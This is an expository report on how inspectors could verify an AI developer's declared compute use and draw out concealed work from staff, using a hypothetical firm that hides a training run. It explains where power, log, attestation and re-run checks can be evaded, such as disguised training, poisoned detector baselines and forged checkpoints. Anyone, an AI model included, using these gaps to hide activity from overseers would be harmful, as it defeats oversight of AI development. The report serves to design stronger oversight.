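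### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors do a similar subtraction at plants that handle plutonium or enriched uranium. They take the opening stock, add what arrived, and subtract what left and what remains. They call the difference material unaccounted for. It is rarely zero, even when no one has diverted any material, because measurements contain errors and material collects in pipes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore compares the difference with the expected measurement error before deciding whether the difference is a concern.

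A small percentage of a large stock can still be dangerous. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Similarly, if Tarnbrook doubled its computing and its accounting kept the same percentage accuracy, it could hide a training run twice as large.

An unexplained 3% can also turn out to be harmless. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977, about 3% of the total. Officials later attributed most of the gap to waste and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. The plant needed years of measurement and recalculation to work this out, whereas Tarnbrook's inspectors have four months.

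AI inspectors also can't measure past computing the way nuclear inspectors can remeasure plutonium, which usually remains somewhere. Computing done in May leaves only records and perhaps the finished model for inspectors to examine in September.

The IAEA also uses seals, cameras and checks of a plant's design, because subtraction alone would miss too much. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers each of the agency's tools as a possible model for AI.

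### Evidence that staff don't control

Inspectors of an AI developer can also combine several sources. The ratings in the table are judgements, except for the error for power use, which was measured.

| Evidence | Readiness in late 2026 | Likely error | Whom inspectors must trust | Cost to confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase and shipping records | Usable now | Small for chips bought directly; unknown for resold ones | Manufacturers, shippers and cloud providers | Low; reveals capacity and spending |
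| Physical counts | Usable now | Small in rooms the inspectors can enter | Hardly anyone, if inspectors choose the rooms and racks | Low to moderate; reveals layout and equipment |
| Power use | Meters usable now; converting power to operations still experimental | At best about 6% of capacity in one study | Whoever controls the meter | Low for a building; higher for detailed readings of each chip |
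| Network measurements | Mostly designs | Unknown | Makers and installers of the device | High if inspectors can read the traffic; low if only hashes leave |
| Tamper-evident logs | Usable now | Very small for later changes; unlimited for false or missing entries | Whoever makes the original entry | Low until someone opens the log |
| Hardware attestation | Available on some chips, but probably not secure against a determined owner | Very small if the chip is secure; unlimited if it isn't | The chip's manufacturer | Low |
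| Re-running training segments | Tested in limited experiments; harder for reinforcement learning | Depends on the size of the sample | Whoever runs the computer that repeats the work | High; needs the model, data and code |
| Cryptographic proofs | Experimental and slow | Almost none for the computation proved | The mathematics and the software that applies it | Very low |

Manufacturers can list the serial numbers of the chips they sold, and inspectors can look for those numbers in the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. This would work best for new chips, since many existing ones have already changed hands or moved without anyone tracking them. A manufacturer might also leave chips off its list to protect a valued customer, so inspectors should compare the list with shipping and customs records.

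In the data centre, the inspectors choose servers at random and compare their serial numbers with the operator's list. They also look for unmetered generators and for power cables that bypass the meters. Tamper-evident cameras and seals can reveal whether anyone moves the chips after the inspectors leave. The count establishes only how much computing Tarnbrook could have done.

**Power use.** A meter outside the chips gives readings that staff can't change through software. The difficulty is converting them to operations. Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power draw as

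power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter shows only the total power drawn. The energy used per operation varies with the clock speed, the data, and how precisely the chip stores numbers, all of which the operator controls. A small amount of inefficient work can therefore draw the same power as a large amount of efficient work.

Kimpson and colleagues used measurements of NVIDIA's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing a power record might not rule out. In the worst case it was 116% of what the machine could do at full speed, because hidden work can use a faster number format than declared work. Restricting the operator and re-running the declared work reduced the figure to 5.9% at best. Tarnbrook's chips could do about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at full speed, so even the best figure would leave room for 4.6 × 10²⁵ hidden operations, more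 than four times the undeclared run. These limits are deliberately cautious, and a real company might not be able to hide that much, but the calculation also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place.

Power readings alone also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The paper cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy on one dataset, but the software also used data on network traffic and activity inside the machines.

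A newer method checks whether a chip's electrical behaviour matches its declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test on one NVIDIA H200 chip, with a current sensor clamped to its power supply. Kimpson trained a detector only on recordings of the chip idling and running a model for users, and the detector flagged anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of undeclared training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training among declared work, the detector found all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

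This is a promising result for a single chip running a small model. But if 100,000 chips produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They could perhaps respond only when hundreds of connected chips triggered alarms together, since a large training run would affect them all. Kimpson did not test this approach, or whether an operator could fool the detector by adjusting the disguise. Two earlier studies that Kimpson summarises trained detectors on labelled examples of AI training. Those detectors were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary tests, but caught less than half of the training under some disguises that were not in the examples.

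The detector can also fail without warning if the company secretly trains a model while inspectors make the reference recordings, because the detector then learns to treat training as normal. Inspectors therefore need to supervise the recordings, make them on several days, and later run known training jobs to check that the detector still detects them. The test jobs should resemble the hidden work that is hardest to detect, because a faulty detector may still catch obvious training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspection, which calls for an explanation but doesn't establish a violation.

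**Network measurements and logs.** Chips that train a large model together must exchange data constantly. A device on the network could record this traffic and reveal an undeclared job. According to Baker and colleagues, recording all traffic between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign the surrounding hardware. Devices further from the chips would be easier to install but would record less. The traffic must also be unencrypted, or the company must share the keys.

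*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that copies all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, then stores a timestamped hash of the copy. Inspectors could later ask the company to show that its declared jobs match the stored hashes. The company's data would remain secret until then. The design is schematic, so its error rate and cost are unknown.

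A tamper-evident log is simpler. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so if someone changes an old entry, the hashes no longer match. If Tarnbrook sends the latest hash to an outside custodian every hour, its staff can't rewrite last month's job records unnoticed. But they can still give a job a false label when they first record it, or run it on a machine that the log doesn't cover. The method is cheap and protects secrets well, so a developer could reasonably adopt it long before any inspection.

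**Hardware attestation.** Some chips can use a built-in secret key to sign a message stating which software they are running. These machine-generated records differ from the formal company attestations that OpenAI may give Apollo. A related feature, confidential computing, lets a chip run a test on a secret model and reveal only the result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy nonprofit.

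If the chips were secure, this would be the most precise evidence available, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current ones are. They cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD security technologies of this kind. Some flaws are in the chip itself, and no software update can repair them. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A signed message also covers only the job that produced it, so inspectors would need assurance that the chip can't run anything without signing for it.

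**Re-running samples of training.** The inspectors can choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them on a separate computer, and check whether the result matches the later checkpoint. Tarnbrook saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints of its main run. Repeating ten segments would take about 1% of the original computing, or five weeks on 1,000 chips at 40% utilisation. If 20% of the segments were false, ten checks would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one. If 3% were false, the chance would be about 26%.

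The result won't match exactly, because chips can produce tiny random differences even when they repeat the same calculation. Inspectors have to allow for these differences without being so lenient that a forgery would pass. A company might also construct plausible checkpoints without having done the declared training. Baker and colleagues describe defences, such as not letting the company choose the starting point or the order of the training data. These defences have had only limited tests. Randomising the order also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as often happens in reinforcement learning. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers that kind of training.

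Re-running segments also exposes the model, its data and its code, so the inspectors may have to do it on an isolated computer at Tarnbrook, as they might when using AI to read Tarnbrook's records.

**Cryptographic proofs.** A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. Creating the proof takes far longer than creating the answer. In *zkLLM* (Sun et al., 2024), it took up to 15 minutes to prove one calculation that a 13-billion-parameter model would normally do in seconds at most. Proving all the work of a trillion-parameter model is therefore not practical yet.

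A valid proof can also establish less than it seems to. Kimpson and colleagues cite work in which a "hollow" model passed proofs of this kind with little computation. They also point out that proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation. A company could prove every job it declared but leave out the one that mattered, so inspectors would still need an account of the remaining chip-hours.

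### Wrong labels and unsafe models

Tarnbrook could make its account balance by declaring the spring run as "experiments". The label wouldn't look strange, because experiments can take up most of a developer's computing. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) examined the development of Moshi, a speech model, and found that training the final models took less than 4% of the computing, while designing and tuning them took 71%. An honest developer can therefore report a lot of computing that never led to a product, and inspectors would have to examine the runs declared as experiments to find one that did.

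Inspectors can start with the largest experiments, ask for the resulting models, and re-run parts of the training to check that the declared code and data produced them. This can expose a false technical description, such as a training run labelled as testing. It may not reveal what a model is used for, because a team could accurately describe how it trained the model without mentioning that colleagues have been using it ever since.

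Accounting also can't show whether a model is safe. Two models that each took 10²⁵ operations to train look the same in the account, even if one learned from medical textbooks and the other from instructions for making pathogens. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking that a company did its declared work from checking that the resulting models meet the rules. Inspectors still need to test the models.

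Some dangerous work also takes too little computing to show up in these checks. Retraining a finished model to remove its safeguards may take a tiny fraction of the computing used to create it. The methods Baker and colleagues review are mainly for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Better algorithms will let developers do more with the same computing, so an amount of unaccounted-for computing that seems harmless this year may be enough for a dangerous model in a few years.

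### Verifying agreements between countries

Much of this research originally addressed how rival governments could check each other's AI development. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme with three parts. Chips would occasionally save a trace of the model they were training. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors where that model came from. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large secret cluster.

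Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They think governments might install separate devices, such as network monitors, after several months of focused work, while new security features inside chips would take years to spread.

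Harack and colleagues also propose a neutral data centre that the countries would build and guard together. Equipment in each country would record hashes of the code and data that its chips used. If a question arose, the country would send the encrypted originals to the neutral centre, where a program would check them against the hashes, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result of that test. This would solve much of the confidentiality problem with re-running training, but both sides would have to trust the building, the machines and the program.

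Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three are technical, using chip security features, network monitors, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They think that the methods that rely on people could start soonest, and that states could probably get around the technical ones until research advances considerably. Harack and colleagues consider evidence from staff too unreliable to support an agreement by itself. The two views are compatible if governments begin with inspectors and interviews while they develop the equipment. Experiments in 2026 improved the equipment somewhat, but Kimpson's detector has not yet been tested on even a small cluster.

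The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for continuous on-site verification of chip use and for re-running declared jobs. It would also allow limits on the connections between chips. These limits would make large-scale training difficult while still letting existing models answer users, which would reduce the need to detect every hidden job. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines the technical side of such agreements and deliberately leaves out the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Those problems may be harder to solve, because a government would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most valuable buildings.

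Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many of its methods could also support domestic regulation. Inspecting one company is easier in some ways. A government might order a chip manufacturer or a power company to falsify its records, but Tarnbrook cannot, so invoices and electricity bills are better evidence about Tarnbrook than about a government. However, a government that finds an unexplained 3% of computing use can threaten sanctions or export controls, while Tarnbrook's inspectors can ask for an explanation and, if their contract allows, report that they didn't get one.

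## Questioning staff who may be coached or afraid

If 3% of Tarnbrook's computing remains unexplained, the inspectors need somebody to tell them what the machines were doing. Staff can also explain things that aren't in any record, such as why a team switched off a monitor. But the people who know most may be afraid to talk, and their managers may have told them what to say.

### Choosing whom to see

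Tarnbrook has 800 employees, and the inspectors have time for 60 interviews. Suppose 40 employees know about the spring run, and each has a 10% chance of disclosing it if an inspector asks directly. If the inspectors pick 60 names at random, they will interview about three of the 40, and the chance that at least one discloses the run is about 26%. If they pick people using job records and test requests, and 20 of the 60 know about the run, the chance rises to about 88%. Both figures are probably too high, because the employees' choices are unlikely to be independent.

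The inspectors should still draw perhaps 15 of the names at random, since managers can guess the obvious choices and prepare them. The rest of the list should include junior staff, who often ran the jobs that their managers describe. It should also include contractors, who aren't on the staff list, and people who have left. Former staff can talk away from the premises and no longer have a manager to fear, but they may have a grudge, still own shares, or still be bound by confidentiality. Tarnbrook should release them in writing from any duty that would stop them from talking to the inspectors. The inspectors can find former staff by comparing old organisation charts with the current one.

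Interviewing many people also protects the few who disclose something. If inspectors talk to five employees and ask for a particular file the next morning, managers have five suspects. If they interview 60, for a similar length of time and with the same core questions, managers have 60 suspects. Interviews with people who probably know nothing are therefore worth the time. The 15 or so employees whom METR interviewed at Anthropic had much less of this protection.

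Interviewing many staff doesn't protect someone who reveals a detail that only one person knew. The inspectors should first look for the same fact in the records, as with OpenAI's attestation rule. They can also wait a week and request the relevant file along with 49 others.

### Managers and lawyers in the room

Inspectors should interview staff without a manager present. American workplace safety inspectors have a legal right to question employees privately, but AI evaluators need a contract for this. METR included private interviews in its October proposals. Inspectors should make every interview private, because staff who have to ask for privacy look as if they have something to say.

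Tarnbrook may want its own lawyer to sit in. American company lawyers who question staff normally begin with an Upjohn warning, named after a 1981 Supreme Court case. They explain that they represent the company and not the employee, that the conversation is privileged, and that only the company can waive the privilege. An employee with a friendly lawyer beside him during an inspection may assume that the lawyer is there to protect him. The inspectors should tell him plainly whom the lawyer works for.

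The company does have a legitimate interest here, because an employee might accidentally reveal legal advice or a secret outside the agreed scope. Its lawyer can address this risk in a written briefing for all staff, which the inspectors read first. During an interview, the lawyer can wait outside, and the employee can leave the room to ask whether a subject is off limits. An employee who wants legal help should choose his own lawyer, and Tarnbrook should pay.

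Managers should also agree not to ask staff afterwards what they told the inspectors. The inspectors can't enforce this completely, but the rule gives an employee a polite reason to refuse to answer. The inspectors should promise only what they can deliver. They can explain who will read their notes and when they might have to break a confidence, but they can't guarantee that nobody will guess who said what.

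### Asking for detail that records can confirm

Asking an employee which version of the model they tested last, when the test finished, and who received the result is more useful than asking whether the safety testing was adequate, which invites an opinion. Inspectors can compare the factual answers with logs, and an evasive employee has to choose between telling the truth, making a false statement and claiming not to remember.

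Sincere opinions can still be wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. By 2026 the tools were far better, and The Indian Express reported that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as without AI. That figure came from informal Slack polls and interviews. It may reflect a real improvement, but an inspector would need to check what the employees had produced before relying on it.

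Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on staff opinion to argue that its Opus 4.6 model couldn't easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR, the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. METR (2026) considered the survey little evidence about overall risk, citing its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The same weaknesses would make a survey easy to slant, although this was not a case of concealment.

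### Why demeanour is a poor guide

Inspectors may be little better than chance at telling when someone is lying, even if they feel that they can. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering more than 24,000 people who judged whether others were lying. Without special aids or training, people were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truthful statements. Professionals such as police officers did no better.

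If six of the 60 people interviewed at Tarnbrook lied, and the inspectors judged them as accurately as the people in these studies did, the inspectors would suspect about 24 people, 21 of them honest, and miss three of the six liars. Many of the studies used students with little at stake, so a lying engineer who is frightened might give more away. But an honest engineer would be frightened too, and inspectors could easily mistake his fear for guilt.

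### Holding back evidence

Inspectors do better if they compare what a person says with evidence that the person doesn't know they have. Psychologists call this the strategic use of evidence. Suppose Tarnbrook's secured files include a request in May to test a model called Heron, which isn't on the declared list. The inspectors would question the head of testing in this order:

1. They ask an open question, such as which models his team received in the spring.
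2. They ask about innocent explanations without mentioning Heron. Could other teams submit requests? Did any model have more than one name?
3. They say that a record seems to show another model, and let him respond.
4. They show him the request and ask him to explain the difference.

If the inspectors showed him the request first, he could fit his story to it. If they asked for his account but skipped the second step, he could later say that Heron was only another name for a declared model.

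*Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Maria Hartwig and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which 82 police trainees each questioned one mock suspect, who was either lying or telling the truth. Trainees who had been taught strategic use of evidence judged 85% of the cases correctly, against 56% for the others. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when questioned by the trained group, which gave those trainees a better basis for judgement than demeanour. Results were weaker in a later trial by Timothy Luke and colleagues (2016) with 59 American officers, where trained officers were right 65% of the time and untrained ones 43%.

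In these experiments, the truth was known and the mock suspect had agreed to take part. Tarnbrook's head of testing could have had months to prepare and a lawyer to advise him. If he says he can't remember, he gives no false account for the request to contradict. The technique also becomes less effective as colleagues discuss their interviews, so the inspectors should interview the people closest to Heron on the same day and keep their best evidence for last.

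A contradiction can have an innocent explanation. The head of testing may have forgotten one request among hundreds, or a deputy may have handled it. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without letting them unduly influence the conclusions. Individual employees need the same opportunity before an inspector treats a contradiction as deception.

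### Coached workers in factories

Factory auditors have long faced rehearsed answers. *Secrets, Lies, and Sweatshops* (2006), by Dexter Roberts and Pete Engardio in BusinessWeek, described a Chinese pen factory that supplied Walmart and had repeatedly failed audits over pay and working hours. A manager there said he had paid a consultant $5,000 for help with the next one. The consultant advised him on producing convincing false records, prepared managers for the auditors' questions, and suggested getting workers with grievances out of the factory on the day of the audit. According to the manager, the factory passed without changing its practices.

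The Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour groups, found coaching more widely in *Looking for a Quick Fix* (2005), which drew on interviews with 670 workers at 40 factories in eight countries. Managers told workers what to say and warned that the factory could lose its orders after a bad audit. That warning explains why workers might help to conceal their own mistreatment. The campaign opposed the audit industry's methods and didn't claim to have a random sample, so its research can't show how common coaching was. Tarnbrook's staff could receive much the same warning, because the company's share listing is four months away.

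Coaches can prepare people for the questions they expect. In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), Aldert Vrij and colleagues separately interviewed pairs of people who had eaten lunch together or were pretending they had. The liars had prepared for the usual questions, but not for being asked where things were in the restaurant or to draw it. Comparing the partners' answers, especially their drawings, correctly classified up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers. Tarnbrook's inspectors could ask two engineers separately to sketch how a model gets from training to release, or to describe what went wrong on an ordinary Tuesday in May.

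Matching phrases are weaker evidence of coaching than they seem, because people who work together also talk alike. Inspectors can ask each person early in the interview what preparation they received. An honest company will have told its staff something, if only to cooperate and protect customer data, so a whole team that denies any preparation may be hiding what it was told.

### Interviews in Iraq, 2002–2003

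UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had stronger interview rights than any AI evaluator has today. Under Security Council Resolution 1441 of November 2002, they could question people privately, wherever they chose, and could take interviewees and their families abroad for the interviews.

These rights achieved little at first. On 27 January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons, told the Security Council that his team had asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad. They would speak only at the Iraqi government's monitoring office or with an Iraqi official present. Blix thought they might want proof they hadn't said anything the authorities would dislike. By 7 March, 10 of the 38 people asked had accepted a private interview, seven of them in the previous week, after Iraq began encouraging them. Blix still doubted that anyone could speak freely inside the country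 and planned to ask for interviews abroad. The inspectors withdrew on 18 March before holding any abroad.

An interview abroad would have protected people only while they stayed away. Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run weapons programmes, talked to UN inspectors in Jordan in 1995. He returned to Iraq the following February, and gunmen killed him within days. An AI employee faces nothing comparable, but an interview in a hotel doesn't protect her from her manager once she is back at work.

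After the invasion, American-led investigators found that Iraq had held no stockpiles of the banned weapons. So the scientists' reluctance was not a sign of a hidden arsenal, though American officials had presented it as one. People may insist on a witness because they fear their employer, even if they have no secret to protect. If a Tarnbrook engineer wants the company's lawyer present, the inspectors should record that the interview wasn't private and give his reassurances less weight, but they shouldn't treat the request as evidence of concealment.

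### Surveys that add noise to the answers

Some employees won't disclose anything to an inspector in person, even in private. A protected survey is easier for them to answer because it adds random noise to the answers, so no single answer incriminates anyone. Inspectors can still estimate how many employees would truthfully answer "yes". The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the first version in 1965.

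Suppose the inspectors ask 300 randomly chosen Tarnbrook staff, "In the past year, has anyone asked you to keep a safety problem from an outside evaluator?" Each person privately rolls a die before answering. They say "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2 and answer truthfully otherwise. A "yes" may therefore mean only that the die landed on 1 or 2.

If a share s of the staff would truthfully say yes, the expected share of recorded yeses is

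y = 1/3 + (2/3) × s

If 130 of the 300 say yes, y is about 0.433, so the estimate is

s = (0.433 − 0.333) ÷ 0.667 = 15%

The standard error is the usual one for a percentage, divided by 0.667 because the noise has diluted the truthful answers:

√(0.433 × 0.567 ÷ 300) ÷ 0.667 ≈ 4.3 percentage points

The 95% interval runs about two standard errors each way, from 7% to 23%. If all 300 people had answered a direct question honestly and 15% had said yes, the interval would have been 11% to 19%. To match that precision with the die, the inspectors would need about 1,300 people, more than Tarnbrook employs. The protection is therefore worth the loss of precision only if many people would lie or stay silent when asked directly.

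An accurate estimate also depends on people obeying the die. Some will say "no" on a 1 or 2 because they don't want even a meaningless "yes" next to their name. If a quarter of those who rolled a 1 or 2 did this, a true figure of 15% would produce an estimate of only 2.5%. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that people often disobey in this way. It also warns that the protection can fail if the survey is repeated, since a "yes" becomes incriminating once everyone with nothing to report says "no".

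Boudreau and colleagues therefore have the survey system add the noise, a method they call hard garbling. The system always records a "yes" as a "yes", but changes a random share of "no" answers to "yes". It can also fix the number of forced answers in advance. If it forced a "yes" for exactly 100 of the 300 people in the Tarnbrook example, the inspectors would not have to allow for chance variation in that number.

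| Design | 95% interval for an estimate of 15% from 300 people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 11% to 19% | Frightened people may say "no" |
| Private die | 7% to 23% | People may disobey the die |
| System changes each "no" with probability 1/3 | 7% to 23% | People must trust whoever runs the system |
| System forces exactly 100 answers | 10% to 20% | Less protection if the records leak |

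### Why noise protects informants

In the Tarnbrook example, the chance that a person who recorded a "yes" has a true answer of "yes" is 0.15 ÷ 0.433, or about 35%. A manager who saw the recorded answer would have more reason to suspect the person than before, but the suspicion would still probably be wrong. A "yes" to a direct question would leave no doubt.

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) explains that this doubt matters even if nobody leaks an answer, because managers learn something whenever investigators act on a tip. In the model, an investigator relies on an informant to report a misbehaving manager, who threatens to retaliate if the investigator intervenes. The published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró I Miquel, 2019), shows that an investigator who responds closely to what the informant says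 helps the manager target his threats.

For example, a Tarnbrook manager might warn his team that everyone will lose their bonus if the inspectors search their files. If the inspectors search only after a tip and the threat keeps everyone quiet, no search happens and he never has to carry out the threat. But if the inspectors also search a third of all teams at random, he may have to punish a team that stayed silent. He would then lose good staff, and the others would learn that silence doesn't protect their bonuses. If he doesn't carry out the threat, they will learn to ignore it.

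Inspectors must therefore sometimes act without a tip and sometimes fail to act on one. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first making it safe enough for people to complain, then increasing enforcement without letting each intervention reveal more about whether someone complained. Suppose inspectors begin by searching 20% of teams with a complaint and 5% of the others. If they later raise these rates to 80% and 20%, a search is still four times as likely after a complaint, so the manager can infer no more from it than before. To search every team with a serious complaint and keep that ratio, inspectors would have to search a quarter of the other teams, which a small group may not be able to do.

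### The Bangladesh experiment

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 workers, whose senior managers wanted to know more about how supervisors treated staff. The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers from 112 teams at two of its factories. They did this by phone outside working hours, after asking each worker to choose a time when they could talk privately. About 63% of the workers they tried to recruit took part, and they couldn't reach most of the rest.

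The researchers asked workers whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They randomly assigned some workers to direct questions and others to hard garbling, in which the system changed a fifth of "no" answers to "yes". Interviewers explained that a "yes" would always stay a "yes", but at least one in every five workers' answers would be recorded as "yes" regardless of what they said. The researchers also varied whether interviewers spent time building rapport and whether they asked which team the worker belonged to.

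| | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported under ordinary direct questions | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Increase due to hard garbling, in percentage points | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Relative increase | 45% | 290% | 271% |
| Estimated rate across all surveys with garbling | 13.5% | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| Teams with at least one victim | 72% | 25% | 40% |
| Of those teams, share with two or more | 17% | 14% | 8% |

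The last two rows count only workers willing to report under garbling, and the estimates are fairly uncertain. Even so, most of these victims appear to have been the only one among the surveyed workers on their team. A rule requiring two people to complain would have missed most cases. AI inspectors who want a second source should therefore look for a record that supports an employee's account rather than insist on another witness.

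Building rapport had no clear overall effect. It may have made men less willing to report, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Leaving out the team's name also made little difference in most cases. Some evidence suggested that garbling worked better when combined with these measures, but it was statistically clear only for threats. An inspector who is good at putting people at ease shouldn't assume this will get them to disclose a problem.

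The researchers checked whether workers were confused. About 9% got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted those workers' answers as "no", garbling still increased reports by 3.6 to 3.8 points. They also asked everyone another sensitive question directly, and workers in the garbling group were no more likely to say "yes". This suggests that they understood when the protection applied, though the researchers couldn't rule out that the reassuring words in the explanation mattered more than the garbling. They propose testing this by keeping the same words but forcing only one answer in 100.

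The researchers also had no independent record of what supervisors had done, so they couldn't confirm that the extra reports were true. They assumed that nobody falsely claimed to be a victim, which is plausible where such a claim carries a stigma. They found no consistent sign that workers eligible for promotion used the survey to damage their supervisors. False answers may be more tempting at an AI developer, where some staff strongly favour or oppose slowing the industry. The garment workers were reporting harm to themselves, whereas an engineer who reports a hidden test has less to gain personally. The experiment is good evidence that deniability can make frightened people more willing to report, but the effect may be much larger or smaller at an AI developer.

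### Using a protected survey at an AI developer

Noise protects people less if their manager already suspects them. Suppose a manager at Tarnbrook thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular member of his three-person team would report him. If he saw a recorded "yes" from that person, his suspicion would rise to 75%. Fixing the number of forced answers can make this worse. If a manager knows that the system forced exactly two answers in a team of ten, and a leaked record contains three yeses, he can tell that at least one is genuine. The inspectors should therefore combine small teams into larger groups and fix the number of forced answers only across the whole survey.

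Inspectors should also avoid asking the same person the same question again with new random noise. Someone with nothing to report has only a 0.4% chance of being forced to say yes five times in a row, so a person who says yes five times almost certainly meant it at least once.

Staff may distrust whoever runs the system, and AI engineers know better than most people how easily software can keep an extra copy of their answers. In Bangladesh, the interviewer also heard each worker's real answer, and the researchers discarded one interviewer's surveys because that person didn't follow the procedure for recording answers. Tarnbrook's inspectors could publish the survey's code, run it on their own server, and let staff answer from their own phones, but this wouldn't prove that the server is running the published code. Boudreau and colleagues accept that rolling a die may be better where people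 don't trust the surveyors, because respondents control the noise themselves. The inspectors might let staff choose between the two methods, provided that they analyse the two groups separately.

The inspectors also can't use the survey to locate a problem. An estimate of 15% across 300 people doesn't show which team is affected, and an estimate for a department of 30 would have a margin of error of about 27 percentage points each way. Boudreau and colleagues estimated how many teams had a victim by combining information from all 112 teams, without reliably identifying which teams those were. It would be unfair to discipline a manager on such evidence. The inspectors can use the overall estimate to decide how many more files to read, then choose the files by other means.

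A protected survey is much better at measuring a common practice than at finding one large secret. If 40 of Tarnbrook's 800 staff knew about the spring run, a survey of 300 would typically give an estimate of 5%, with an interval from below zero to about 13%. The inspectors couldn't distinguish that result from one at a company with nothing to hide. But if the question about being asked to hide problems from evaluators gave an estimate of 15%, even the low end of the interval would mean that about 50 employees had been asked. The inspectors would then have good reason to doubt reassuring interviews throughout the company.

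## Giving staff a safe way to report

Tarnbrook's inspectors might learn from a protected survey that managers have asked many staff to hide problems, but they still need someone to tell them where to look. An employee who kept quiet in an interview may speak up from home a month later if she can do so safely. The inspectors also need to hear from people they never thought to interview.

### Four channels

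Someone who knows about Tarnbrook's spring run could report it inside the company, to the board, to the inspectors or to a regulator.

| Channel | Who learns the reporter's identity | Who can act | How retaliation could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | Her manager or the hotline staff, and often lawyers and security staff once an inquiry starts | Managers, who can fix a problem fastest but may have caused it | A poor review, a lost bonus, or dismissal for some other stated reason |
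| The board | The directors who read the report, and usually the company lawyer who handles their papers | Directors, who can overrule or replace the chief executive | Executives guess the source from the directors' questions |
| The inspectors | One or two inspectors, or nobody if she stays anonymous | Inspectors, who can request records and publish findings but can't order a change | Managers guess the source from the records requested, or find traces of the contact on her phone |
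| A regulator | The officials on the case, and possibly a court later | Officials with legal powers, if the law covers the problem | The company learns of the investigation and looks for the source |

The internal channel is more useful than a sceptical inspector might expect. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied hotline reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies whose staff reported more later had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% lower settlements over three years. The study was observational, and well-run companies may simply get both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Even so, a hotline that receives no reports is not a good sign. Companies using the hotline provider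 NAVEX typically receive about 1.5 reports a year for every 100 employees, so Tarnbrook might expect about 12 a year, mostly about ordinary workplace disputes. If it had received none, the inspectors should ask staff whether they know the hotline exists and what happened to the last person who used it.

An internal report achieves little if the person who receives it is hiding the problem. The board is a better choice in that case, but directors work part-time and get most of their information from the managers they oversee. A director who asks the chief executive about an undeclared model may reveal that someone reported it and still get a false answer.

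In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with about 17% of detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the main securities regulator. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have been fired, pushed out or moved to different duties. This figure relies on the employees' own accounts and covers only public cases, so it probably overstates the risk of reporting quietly. But colleagues deciding whether to speak up hear about the same public cases.

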